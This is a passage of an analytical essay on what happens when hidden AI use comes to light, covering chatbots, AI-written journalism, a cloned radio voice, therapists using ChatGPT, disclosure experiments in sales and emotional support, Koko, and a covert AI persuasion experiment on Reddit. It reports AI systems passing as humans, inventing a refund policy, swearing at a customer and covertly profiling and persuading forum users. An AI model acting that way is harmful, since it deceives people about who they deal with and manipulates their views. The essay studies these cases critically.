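Hidden AI does not always cause a backlash when it comes to light. In spring 2016 Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added an AI system called Jill Watson to the team of teaching assistants on an online course. It answered routine questions on the class forum, such as when assignments were due. The roughly 300 students learned that Jill was an AI only near the end of the term. They were mostly amused or impressed, and one had been about to nominate Jill as an outstanding teaching assistant.

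Goel hid the AI for months and gave it a woman's name, so the concealment was at least as thorough as Theo's. It was easier to forgive because the course was about artificial intelligence, human assistants were on the same forum, and Goel revealed the secret himself. The answers were also good. The early ones were not, so the team had people check them before students saw them. Later the system posted directly, but only when its confidence was at least 97%.

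This threshold protected students from mistakes, but it made the system look more capable than it was. Suppose an AI could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but posts only the 40 answers it is surest of, and 39 of them are right. To students, the AI appears to be 97.5% accurate, because people quietly answer the other 60 questions. Students who rightly trust the posted answers would be wrong to expect the same accuracy if the university later let the AI answer everything.

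The largest of these cases involved no revelation. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company gave agents an AI tool that suggested replies during text chats, which they could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the tool in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

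The suggestions appeared only on the agent's screen, so customers probably did not know that AI was helping to write the replies, and any credit for its help went to the human agents. Customers' politeness shows that they liked the service, but not that they would accept AI-assisted replies if they knew about them.

### Concealment, errors, stakes and access to a person

Cases in which nobody hid the chatbot can help show how much concealment mattered. In January 2024 a London musician, Ashley Beauchamp, could not get the delivery company DPD's chatbot to connect him with a person. He got it to write a poem about how terrible the company was, and it also swore at him. In a post reported by Fortune (2024), he complained that DPD had replaced its support chat with "an AI robot thing", so he knew he was talking to AI. DPD switched off the AI part of its chat. In an error much like Sam's, Air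 Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

People can also be angry at AI that isn't hidden, because they don't like it. A pizzeria called Cowabunga! Pizza Pies had an AI answer its phone as a Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtle, so presumably few callers believed they were talking to an employee. *An AI-Powered Ninja Turtle Call Bot Leaves a Pizzeria Shell Shocked* (Selvam, 2026) reported that customers complained and many negative reviews followed.

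| Case | Hidden? | Known error | At stake | Could people reach a person? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplex demonstration | Yes | None | A booking | Operators could take over | Criticism from onlookers |
| Cursor's Sam | Yes | False policy | Use of a paid tool | With difficulty | Cancellations and complaints |
| Theo | Yes | None | A brunch | Unknown | Less trust, booking kept |
| Medical phone agent | Yes | None | An appointment | Yes, for medical questions | Mild annoyance |
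| Jill Watson | Yes | Early ones, mostly caught | Help with a course | Yes | Amusement |
| DPD's chatbot | No | No useful answers, swearing | A parcel | No | Ridicule online |

Concealment alone drew criticism of Duplex and Theo, but the consequences were mild. Sam and the DPD chatbot provoked the angriest reactions, though only one of them was hidden. In both cases, the AI failed and customers struggled to get past it. Jill Watson and the medical phone agent were also hidden, but they mostly worked and people could take over from them, and the reactions were much gentler.

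People mostly want a human when the AI has failed them, so it is hard to tell whether they object to the failure or to the missing human. Other evidence suggests that access to a person matters in its own right. According to TechSpot's *Calling a restaurant?*, a co-owner of the New York restaurant Crave Fishbar liked his AI phone host until he analysed calls from upset customers who were trying to reach someone, some of whom cursed at it. A machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* (2024) lists both complaints, that chatbots impersonate human agents and that they obstruct transfers to real ones. One Cursor customer told Goldman that she gave up on its coding agent after support repeatedly sent the same canned reply, which she thought was "likely AI-generated". The reply didn't fix her problem, whether or not an AI wrote it.

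These cases are very weak evidence of how the stakes affect people's reactions, because the stakes were low in nearly all of them. People might well react much more strongly to both the error and the concealment if a hidden AI gave someone bad medical advice, but none of the AIs in these cases did that.

The comparison probably also overstates the role of errors, since hidden AI often comes to light through errors. Concealment and error are not entirely separate causes, either. Cursor's customers took Sam's mistake for company policy partly because nothing indicated that a bot had written it. Separating their effects would require an experiment that changes only what customers know about the AI, as one field experiment on sales calls did.

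## What happened when hidden AI writing and voices came to light?

Hidden AI writing can upset people a great deal even when it contains no mistakes, because readers often want more than correct text. A customer who asks a support agent about a fee wants the right answer and may not care who typed it. But a letter of condolence contains almost no information, and it comforts people because someone took the time to write it. A reviewer's praise for a tent is useful because the reviewer has slept in it. If a model wrote the letter or the review, the reader loses that value.

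### The comparison with ghostwriting

One objection is that people have always put their names to other people's words. Politicians read speeches their staff wrote, and celebrities publish memoirs written mostly by others. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), the romance novelist Coral Hart knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. A hidden ghostwriter deprives readers of the named author's effort just as a hidden model does, so it isn't clear why using the model should be worse.

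Whether ghostwriting is covert depends on what the audience expects. A president's speech isn't covert in any useful sense, because a reasonable listener expects a speechwriter. Some people argue that everyone knows about ghostwriters, but this is much less true of romance novels, whose readers may well believe that the person on the cover wrote the book. Expectations may also change, and once people expect AI help with office emails, that help won't be covert either.

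Another reply is that a ghostwriter is at least a person, who can understand grief or refuse to write something false. That may be why a condolence letter drafted by a secretary seems better than one drafted by ChatGPT, even if the signer put no more effort into it. But a hired stranger may not care much either, and someone who carefully rewrites an AI draft may care a lot.

The better replies concern what the reader can infer. A long, thoughtful letter used to be evidence that somebody had spent an evening on it, or had paid somebody who did. A model can produce the same letter in seconds, and a recipient who doesn't know this one was used will still take the letter as evidence of effort. Readers also have a rough idea of how often professional journalists get facts wrong, and if AI wrote the article, they are applying that idea to a system with a different error rate. Human ghostwriting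 causes both problems to some degree, but it is expensive, so it was never likely to spread to most private letters or routine articles.

None of these replies shows that hidden AI is always worse than a hidden human, but they suggest asking in each case whether people would have minded as much if a human had secretly done the AI's job.

### CNET's finance articles

In November 2022 the technology news site CNET began publishing AI-drafted basic finance explainers under the byline "CNET Money Staff". CNET (2023) counted 77 of them, about 1% of what the site published in that period, and said that editors had outlined each story and then revised the AI's draft. On 12 January 2023, *CNET is using AI to write stories* (Roush, 2023) reported the news site Futurism's discovery that readers learned about the AI only if they clicked on the byline. Gizmodo also credited an online marketer, Gael Breton,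 and noted that a CNET reporter had written a month earlier that ChatGPT "definitely can't do the job of a journalist".

CNET disclosed its use of AI only behind a click, so anyone who clicked could have exposed it. The errors emerged afterwards, and by 18 January Fogden (2023), in *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles*, was describing them as "fairly basic errors". CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* cites an explainer which suggested that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year. The saver would earn only $300, and $10,300 is the total the account would then hold. CNET then audited all the stories. Its editor, Connie Guglielmo, did not give the number of corrections, but Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* counted 41 corrected stories out of 77, or 53%.

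The 53% figure is hard to interpret. Guglielmo said that only a small number of stories needed substantial correction, and some of the others had problems such as incomplete company names. Human editors had also approved every story, so they shared responsibility for the errors. Futurism's *News Site Admits AI Journalist Plagiarized and Made Stuff Up* (2023) complained that Guglielmo blamed the copied phrases on the editor who had reviewed them rather than on the AI. Most importantly, the figure comes from an audit, and an equally strict audit of CNET's human-written explainers might also have found plenty of mistakes. The manual check of newspaper articles by Russell and colleagues is better evidence here because it examined both AI-written and human-written articles.

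At Cursor, a wrong answer led customers to discover the AI, whereas at CNET people learned about the AI first and then found the errors, probably because they had started looking. If exposure often prompts this kind of checking, exposed AI will seem less reliable than equally faulty AI that nobody has examined.

CNET paused the tool, moved the disclosure to where readers could see it without hovering over the byline, and named the editor responsible for each story. Its later AI policy still allows AI-generated passages in articles if editors have checked them, but prohibits publishing stories written entirely by AI and using AI to test products.

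### Sports Illustrated's invented reviewers

In November 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by people who did not seem to exist. One was Drew Ortiz, who according to his profile had "spent much of his life outdoors". Futurism found his portrait for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. According to The Daily Beast, Futurism also found that the magazine regularly replaced such writers with new ones. When Futurism asked the publisher, the Arena Group, about the writers, their profiles disappeared without explanation.

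*Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* (Bauder, 2023) reports the magazine's explanation that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured it that humans wrote and edited them. The magazine said it did not condone AdVon letting its writers use pen names. An unnamed person at the magazine told Futurism that AI had written some of the content, "no matter how much they say that it's not". The magazine removed the reviews and ended the partnership. Its staff union was horrified and demanded to know what else had been published under the magazine's name.

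If the magazine's account is right, this was close to ordinary ghostwriting, with AI supplying only the faces. The reviews were still deceptive, because the made-up lives outdoors gave readers a false reason to trust the recommendations, which a pen name alone would not have done. A commentary from Santa Clara University similarly treated the synthetic-sounding prose as a lesser problem than the fake authors. Hidden human writers would also fail the check in this case, but the public reaction can't confirm that because most of the people who were angry had heard that AI wrote the articles.

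Tom Rosenstiel, who teaches journalism ethics, told Bauder that there was nothing wrong with experimenting and that "the mistake is in trying to hide it, and in doing it poorly". Other publishers' experience suggests that both mistakes matter. The newspaper chain Gannett published high school sports reports under the byline "LedeAI", which hinted at their origin, but had to pause them in 2023 after people found errors. The Associated Press has automated some earnings reports since 2014 and adds a note to each one. Bauder presents this as an example of openness, though he works for the agency. Those reports also turn structured data into short, predictable stories, which is much easier to do well than explaining compound interest from scratch.

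### "Thy" on the radio

From November 2024, the Sydney station CADA broadcast a four-hour hip-hop show each weekday with a presenter called Thy. In April 2025, after a tip-off, the writer Stephanie Coombes reported in The Carpet's *Meet Thy* that she could find no mention of Thy outside the websites of the station and its owner, ARN, and doubted that Thy existed. ARN then confirmed that it had been trialling AI audio for six months. According to *Thy has been on the radio for six months*, neither the show nor ARN's website had disclosed the AI.

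Thy is a real person. RadioInfo reported that she works in ARN's finance department, and that the name, the voice and the photograph on the website are hers. ElevenLabs software cloned her voice, and AI also generated what the voice said between songs. ElevenLabs stresses that she consented. This makes the show a form of human-fronted AI. Listeners who thought Thy was speaking from the studio were mistaken, although the voice was cloned from hers.

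Although broadcasters have long recorded presenters' links in advance, listeners can normally assume that a radio host chose her words. Many listeners may not care whether she did when she is introducing hip-hop tracks.

The audience figures are consistent with that. Ratings suggested the show reached at least 72,000 people around the time of the exposure. RadioInfo's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reported that the station had just gained 14,000 listeners, for its second-best result ever in the city, but the survey had closed before the news broke. The more useful figure comes from November, seven months later, when RadioInfo's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) put the station's audience at 151,000, with Thy still on air in the mornings and afternoons. The 72,000 seems to refer to one show and the 151,000 to the whole station, so the audience did not necessarily double,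 but there is no sign that listeners left in large numbers. Many may never have heard about the exposure, and others may just have liked the music.

The anger came mainly from people in the industry. Teresa Lim of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, who speaks for people whose work AI voices could replace, wrote that listeners deserved honesty. The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed* recounts that Thy was the only Asian broadcaster on ARN's major stations, and that Lim asked whether the company had thought of Thy as a way to look diverse. That complaint would make little sense if the synthetic voice had been anonymous.

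ARN had broken no rule. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting, did not require stations to tell listeners about AI hosts.

### Therapists who consulted ChatGPT

Attention matters much more in therapy than on music radio. In September 2025, Clarke's *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT* in MIT Technology Review told the story of Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles. The connection was poor during an online session, so Declan suggested that he and his therapist turn off their cameras. The therapist accidentally shared his screen instead, and Declan watched him type Declan's words into ChatGPT and pick from its suggestions. Declan began to anticipate the suggestions and echo them. When he raised it at the next session, the therapist cried and explained that he had felt they had hit a wall.

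Another client, Hope, messaged her therapist about the death of her dog. The reply was consoling, but the therapist had left in ChatGPT's introduction, which offered a "more human, heartfelt version". Hope, who had gone to therapy partly because she had trouble trusting people, felt betrayed.

Neither client complained that the advice was bad. Declan agreed with some of it, and Hope might have been touched by the message if the therapist had deleted one line. So these are fairly clear cases of people losing trust in their therapist's honesty, though they had no particular reason to think worse of ChatGPT.

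The ghostwriting objection is weak here. A client would probably be just as upset to learn that a stranger in the next room was feeding the therapist lines through an earpiece. Therapists discuss clients with supervisors, but clients can expect that, and it normally happens between sessions. Typing a client's words into a commercial chatbot also raises a confidentiality question, which would justify some anger even if the client didn't mind the AI's help.

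### The Vanderbilt condolence email

On 13 February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Three days later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the importance of community. HuffPost reported that the office described the message, in small print at the bottom, as a "paraphrase" from ChatGPT. Laith Kayat, a student whose sister attended Michigan State, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself".

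The office apologised the next day. Associate dean Nicole Joseph called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment", according to Perrotta in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*. Castillo (2023) reported in *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* that two associate deans were stepping back from their duties while the university reviewed the incident.

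The office disclosed its use of AI in this email, however discreetly, although people sometimes cite the email as an example of hidden AI. Kayat objected to the lack of effort. A larger label would not have answered that objection, though a human ghostwriter probably would have. Universities often send statements that several people have drafted, and Vanderbilt's provost had sent a statement about the same shooting a day earlier without causing a scandal. Students presumably don't assume that a provost writes every word alone, but they expect someone to have thought about the people who died.

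The case also shows why an office might prefer to hide its use of AI. If Peabody had left out the small print disclosing it, students might never have known, and two deans might have been spared a review. A better conclusion than blaming the disclosure is that some messages are not worth sending unless a person writes them, because their whole point is that they come from a person.

### Lecture notes and feedback

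In February 2025 Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern University, found an instruction to ChatGPT to "expand on all areas" in her professor's notes on leadership. Hill (2025), in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it*, reports that she then searched his slides and found garbled text and pictures of office workers with extra body parts. As happened at CNET, the use of AI came to light before most of the errors did. Stapleton filed a formal complaint and asked for a refund of her tuition for the course, more than $8,000. The university refused in May, the day after her graduation ceremony.

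She complained partly about hypocrisy, since the syllabus banned unauthorised AI, and partly about money, since she was paying to be taught by a human expert. The professor, Rick Arrowood, said he had run his existing materials through three AI tools to refresh them, had not used the results in class and wished he had checked them more closely. He now thinks professors should disclose when and how they use AI. After the story appeared, the student newspaper, The Huntington News, reported widespread debate about AI in classrooms. Northeastern's recently issued policy requires staff to attribute AI output and check its accuracy.

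Most of the professors Hill interviewed saw nothing wrong with what Arrowood had done. Paul Shovlin, who teaches English at Ohio University, compared it to the long-standing practice of using publishers' lesson plans and case studies, as long as the professor edits the material. This is a strong form of the ghostwriting objection. Students have never expected lecturers to write every handout, so they lose little if AI writes an accurate one. But Arrowood's handouts were inaccurate and he had not noticed, so students weren't getting his judgment either.

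Shovlin was more concerned by the case of Marie, a student at Southern New Hampshire University. Along with Marie's grade, her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT, which included a request for "really nice feedback". The professor said she did read the essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. Marie didn't believe anyone had read hers. After a second professor appeared to do the same, she moved to another university. Shovlin thought feedback was the main value instructors add, because it comes from someone who has read the student's words.

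Hill also found professors who kept quiet about their AI use because students were sceptical of it. The same reasoning leads companies to hide chatbots, and Marie's case suggests how badly this secrecy can turn out when a student discovers the AI use by accident.

### A novel loses its publishers

In 2026, readers alleged that AI had written *C'était ça ou mourir*, the debut novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien and a contender for the Goncourt, one of France's main literary prizes. His Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, at first defended him, according to the headline of *Boréal défend Thélyson Orélien, accusé d'avoir utilisé l'IA* (2026). The Goncourt academy then dropped the book, citing analyses by researchers and journalists, as well as separate allegations that Orélien had plagiarised in earlier work, according to *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI,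 plagiarism allegations* (Glorieux, 2026).

Orélien began compiling evidence of how he had written the novel but gave up by mid-October, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026). A few days later Boréal cut ties with him, saying that metadata in some of his documents showed the use of AI, according to Glorieux-Stryckman's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use* (2026). Boréal will not reprint the novel or publish him again. RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported the next day that Orélien still insists he wrote the book himself. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its planned edition, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) on Entangled Text, a news page run by a company that sells AI writing software.

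Metadata is better evidence than a reader's hunch about style, but it may not show whether a model wrote whole chapters or tidied some sentences. Orélien's decision to stop looking for evidence doesn't prove much either, since he had said he was focusing on his health.

If Boréal is right, Orélien was the deployer and the publisher was one of the people deceived. The case would also be an example of the two kinds of trust moving in opposite directions. The academy had thought the novel good enough to compete for the Goncourt, and Orélien lost his publisher without anyone having to find a flaw in the prose. A reader who learned that AI had written much of the novel would have reason to think better of AI's prose and worse of Orélien. How much their opinions should change depends on how much the AI wrote, which is still in dispute.

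Hart, the romance novelist, has had the opposite experience so far. She told the Guardian that she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, or roughly one every two days, under 21 pen names, and she advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI. Her readers presumably didn't know, and her confession has not obviously hurt her. Her genre may explain part of the difference, because readers who want a new romance every month may care less about the author's struggle than a prize jury does.

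Accusations of hidden AI use can also be wrong. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) covers Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country* over suspected AI use. She says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote it. If she is telling the truth, she was penalized for something she didn't do. Authors who don't use AI face this risk partly because others have hidden their use of it.

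### Comparing the cases

The table covers the main cases of AI writing and voices, along with those from customer service. It leaves out Verizon and O'Connor Mertens, where AI use is only suspected, and the chatbots that were not hidden. It includes Vanderbilt for comparison.

| Case | Form of concealment | Who revealed it | Did an error trigger the discovery? | Reaction | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
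| Google Duplex | Human-sounding voice | Google | No | Criticism from onlookers | Calls identify themselves |
| Cursor's Sam | Human name, no label | The company, after complaints | Yes, a false policy | Cancellations and complaints | Replies labelled |
| Theo | Human name, friendly chat | The customer | No | Less trust, booking kept | None known |
| Medical phone agent | Silence | The caller | No | Mild annoyance | None known |
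| Restaurant booking call | Silence until asked | The AI, when asked | No | Told never to call again | None known |
| Airbnb hosts | Hosts' own names | A guest | No | Not reported | None known |
| Jill Watson | Human name | The lecturer | No | Amusement | None known |
| CNET | Staff byline, buried notice | Futurism and a marketer | No, errors came later | Criticism, then a full audit | Pause, visible notice |
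| Sports Illustrated | Invented authors (AI text disputed) | Futurism | No | Union outrage | Reviews removed, supplier dropped |
| CADA's Thy | Real employee's name and cloned voice | A writer, after a tip-off | No | Industry criticism, audience grew | None known, show continued |
| Two therapists | Therapist's own name | The clients | No, but therapists slipped | Betrayal, confrontation | None known |
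| Vanderbilt email | None, but in small print | The office | No | Anger, two deans stepped back | Apology |
| Northeastern notes | Lecturer's own name | A student | No, a leftover instruction | Complaint, refund refused | Lecturer now favours disclosure |
| Southern New Hampshire feedback | Professor's own name | The professor, by accident | No, a leftover exchange | Confrontation, later a transfer | None known |
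| Orélien's novel (disputed) | Author's own name | Researchers, journalists, then the publisher | No | Lost prize place and publishers | No reprint |

Only one of the 14 cases other than Vanderbilt came to light because the AI got something wrong. Errors therefore seem to lead to discovery less often than the customer-service cases suggested. In three of the others, the person using the AI carelessly left a prompt or a screen in view. At CNET and Northeastern, people found most of the mistakes only after they had discovered the use of AI.

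People also reacted most personally where they had expected a person's attention, such as in therapy, in feedback on an essay and after a shooting. They were calmer when a hidden AI booked a table or introduced a song. Deployers' responses followed a similar pattern. At CNET and Cursor, where the text was mainly useful, adding a label was enough for them to keep using the AI, but nobody at Vanderbilt proposed labelling AI-written condolence emails more clearly.

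Selection could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 1,000 clients discover that their therapists use ChatGPT, and only 50 feel betrayed. If 20% of those 50 tell a journalist and 0.1% of the other 950 do, journalists would hear 10 stories of betrayal and about one of indifference. About 91% of the published stories would then describe betrayal, although 95% of the clients didn't mind. Selection may also explain why the table shows so much carelessness and so few errors, because careful users rarely get caught and people often mistake a hidden AI's errors for human ones.

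A few genuine examples are enough to establish that some people feel betrayed by AI that worked well, however the cases were selected. But because of that selection, we can't tell from cases like these how large the effect is. CADA is the only case with a figure for its whole audience after the exposure, including people who never complained, and that audience grew.

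## Does hiding the AI give a fairer test of how well it works?

Deployers have at least one respectable argument for hiding AI, which is that labels can bias a test of how well it works. If people give lower ratings to anything labelled AI, then an AI that works as well as a person will look worse when both are labelled, because the comparison partly measures prejudice. Wine judges taste from unmarked glasses for a similar reason. So a deployer who wants to know how good its AI is should leave the label off, at least until the results are in.

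The argument for hiding the AI doesn't depend on people disliking algorithms in general. The meta-analyses described earlier found that people favour AI for some tasks, and a label that made the AI seem better would distort the comparison just as much as one that made it seem worse.

A blind test and an open one measure different things, however. The relation between them is simple:

informed difference = quality difference + label effect

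Suppose customers rate human agents 70 out of 100, an AI they believe is human 75, and the same AI 65 when it is labeled as AI. The quality difference is how much better or worse AI does than a human when people believe both are human, which here is 5 points better. The label effect is how much the AI's score changes when people know it is AI, here a drop of 10 points. The informed difference is the change a deployer gets by openly using AI in place of a person, here a drop of 5 points.

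Quality difference: 75 − 70 = +5
Label effect: 65 − 75 = −10
Informed difference: 65 − 70 = −5

Both tests measure something real, but a deployer would judge the AI better than its staff from the blind test alone and worse from the open test alone.

### Sales calls

The best-known effect of labelling an AI was found in sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to calls from chatbots or human workers. The calls concerned loan renewals, and customers were split into six groups (Tannenbaum, *Selling in the Wild*, 2026). Two groups heard from people, either proficient or inexperienced. The other four heard from a bot, which the company disclosed at the start of the call, after the conversation, after a purchase, or not at all (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, 2019).

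Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the bot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. If the proficient workers had made 100 sales, the undisclosed bots would also have made about 100, and the disclosed bots about 20, close to the 25 or so that an equal number of inexperienced workers would have made.

The quality difference was about zero, and nearly all of the informed difference was a label effect. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Because the hidden bots had done so well, Luo and colleagues attributed this to customers' subjective perception of machines.

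The timing results support that explanation, though less clearly. Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced the loss, and the trade magazine Document Strategy reported no negative consequences when disclosure came after the conversation. If those customers had not yet decided whether to buy, they bought after talking with the bot and learning what it was. But if they had already bought, they learned this too late for it to affect the purchase, so their purchases don't show whether disclosure matters.

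Customers who cut the call short may have had no view about how well the bot sells. They may just not have wanted to spend their evening talking to a machine, or may have suspected that a company with automated callers would ring again the next day. In that case, the label didn't distort their judgment of the bot's skill, because they never made one. A lost sale also isn't necessarily a loss to the customer, who may not have needed the loan.

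These outdated bots made highly structured calls, years before chatbots based on large language models became common, and even then customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly to disclosure. Tannenbaum ran a more recent trial from May to September 2026. On 20 websites with staffed chat, some visitors were offered a chat with the site's own sales staff and others with Javo, a language model whose greeting said it was an AI. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with Javo and 11.20% of those with staff went on to buy, book or become a promising lead. In relative terms, Javo's result could plausibly be anything from 5% worse to 6% better than the staff's. Satisfaction was almost identical, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

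Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent review or study registration, so these figures deserve some suspicion. Visitors who dislike AI may also have avoided a chat window labeled as AI, which would have left a friendlier group in the results. And opening a chat while shopping for a sofa is very different from answering a cold call. The trial had no hidden AI, so we can't use it to judge whether the label effect has shrunk since 2019, but it does estimate the informed difference directly. Tannenbaum points out that a disclosed AI and a human are the two options a site can actually deploy. A shop can therefore test which of them sells more without deceiving anyone.

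### Feeling heard

The label effect is less obviously a bias when AI gives emotional support. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Hiding the source from everyone would have shown only the first effect, while disclosing it to everyone would have mixed the two.

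Later studies support the first result more than the second. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which studied support after verbal harassment, people felt much more heard (by 0.82 standard deviations) and better able to cope after replies from a language model than after replies from human experts. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice even when the labels were swapped, which the paper presents as a challenge to Yin and colleagues.

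The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because the label can reduce an AI advantage without eliminating it, which is roughly what Yin and colleagues found. Also, 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, which may mean that the label made little impression. If those participants ignored the label and everyone else reacted to it normally, the measured label effect would shrink by about a third, which might hide a small effect but not a large one.

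*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports the most awkward result for blind testing. People first said whether they would rather chat with an AI or a human, and did not always get their choice. The AI's higher ratings came mainly from people who had wanted an AI. Those who had asked for a human and got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who chatted with a human, but otherwise didn't rate the AI significantly higher. A separate language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, and the two groups' different ratings did not seem to come from differences in the replies.

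The quality of AI support depends partly on who receives it and what they want. A blind test would average over everyone, including people who would have refused the AI if asked. They may not be mistaken. If a lonely person wants to know that somebody listened, telling him that nobody did takes away part of what he came for. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) describe this preference in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

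The wine analogy is limited because the source of a consoling message can be part of its value. Hiding a wine's label removes a bias, since the label shouldn't affect how the wine tastes, but hiding the message's source removes something the recipient would legitimately take into account.

### Koko and the question of who knew

Koko, a mental health nonprofit, ran what people most often cite as a hidden test of AI support, though it may not have been one. Koko's users describe a problem anonymously and get short replies from other users. In October 2022 it let helpers draft replies with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, then send, edit or discard them. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) recounts how cofounder Rob Morris described the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. He said that about 4,000 people had received support, that the AI-drafted messages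 got significantly higher ratings, and that response times fell by half. But he added that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them.

Most readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from its users and then told them. The thread got more than 8 million views and much criticism. Morris then gave a different account, telling Vice that Koko had informed users from the start and saying in a tweet quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology that "everyone knew about the feature". He also told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that the "people" who learned about the machine were himself and his team.

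The accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate what recipients saw from what helpers saw. Recipients saw a notification that someone had replied, followed by "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", according to NBC News's *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). The notification did not explain what the bot had done. Helpers knew whether they had written a reply themselves, and the suggestions came with a disclaimer that began "I'm just a robot". But Graber-Stiehl (2023) reported in Nature that helpers didn't know the suggestions came from GPT-3.

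Koko's bot had previously offered helpers simple openers such as "I've been there". A recipient who knew this could easily have read the notification to mean that a person had picked an opener and written the rest. Koko's welcome message on the chat platform Discord also promised "real people who truly get you". Recipients knew from the notification that a bot was involved, but they probably didn't know that it might have written the whole message, so it seems too generous to say that everyone knew. In the terms used earlier, this was human-fronted AI with a vague disclosure.

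The two accounts also support opposite conclusions about labeling AI. In the first, Koko was a blind test in which people liked the AI's messages until they learned that AI was involved. In the second, people preferred the AI-drafted messages even though these were vaguely labeled, and no user is known to have changed their mind, which would be evidence against the need to hide AI. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* nevertheless reports that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned about the AI. Anyone who cites Koko for that finding is relying on a claim that Morris himself reinterpreted.

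Morris published no data with these figures and told NBC News that he had no official data to share. For the ratings, he gave a p-value (p < .001) but not the size of the difference. The p-value means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. With 15,000 independent ratings in each group, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would have been enough to produce that p-value, and that is too small for anyone to notice while reading a message. The halved response time is easier to believe, because clicking on a finished reply is faster than writing one.

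Even the number of messages is uncertain. Gizmodo reported that helpers sent 30,000 AI-assisted messages, but *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that Koko offered AI help on 30,000 posts and helpers accepted it about half the time. If the second version is right, the comparison has another problem, because helpers chose when to use the AI. They may have used it for easier posts, or the helpers who liked it may have been more conscientious. They could also edit or discard bad drafts. The higher ratings, if they were real, therefore measured GPT-3 combined with a person's judgment about which replies were good enough to send.

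### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI on members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Unlike Koko's users, the members didn't even see a note. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

According to the team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a second model from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply,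 the AI produced 16 drafts, and another model chose the winner in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning draft after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes, and a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

About 17% of generic replies, 18% of personalised ones and 9% of community-aligned ones won a delta, compared with 2.7% of human replies. The claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people comes from these figures. Profiling the posters, which was one of the things that angered people most, did not clearly make replies more persuasive than the generic ones.

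Published counts of the comments differ, mostly because they cover different things. The team's abstract reports comments on 1,061 posts, of which the team analysed 478 after discarding posts that had since disappeared. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, from the archive that Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. Some of the extra comments are probably later ones, because the team wrote its abstract while the experiment was still going on. The archive also covers five Reddit forums rather than one. Jaidka and Ahmed found 33 accounts in the data, though they mention 34 elsewhere.

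Dropping 583 of 1,061 posts is worrying, since people might be more likely to delete a post when the discussion went badly for them. But the dropped posts can't explain the whole result. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 analysed replies won deltas. Even if no reply on the dropped posts had won a delta, the rate would be about 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline.

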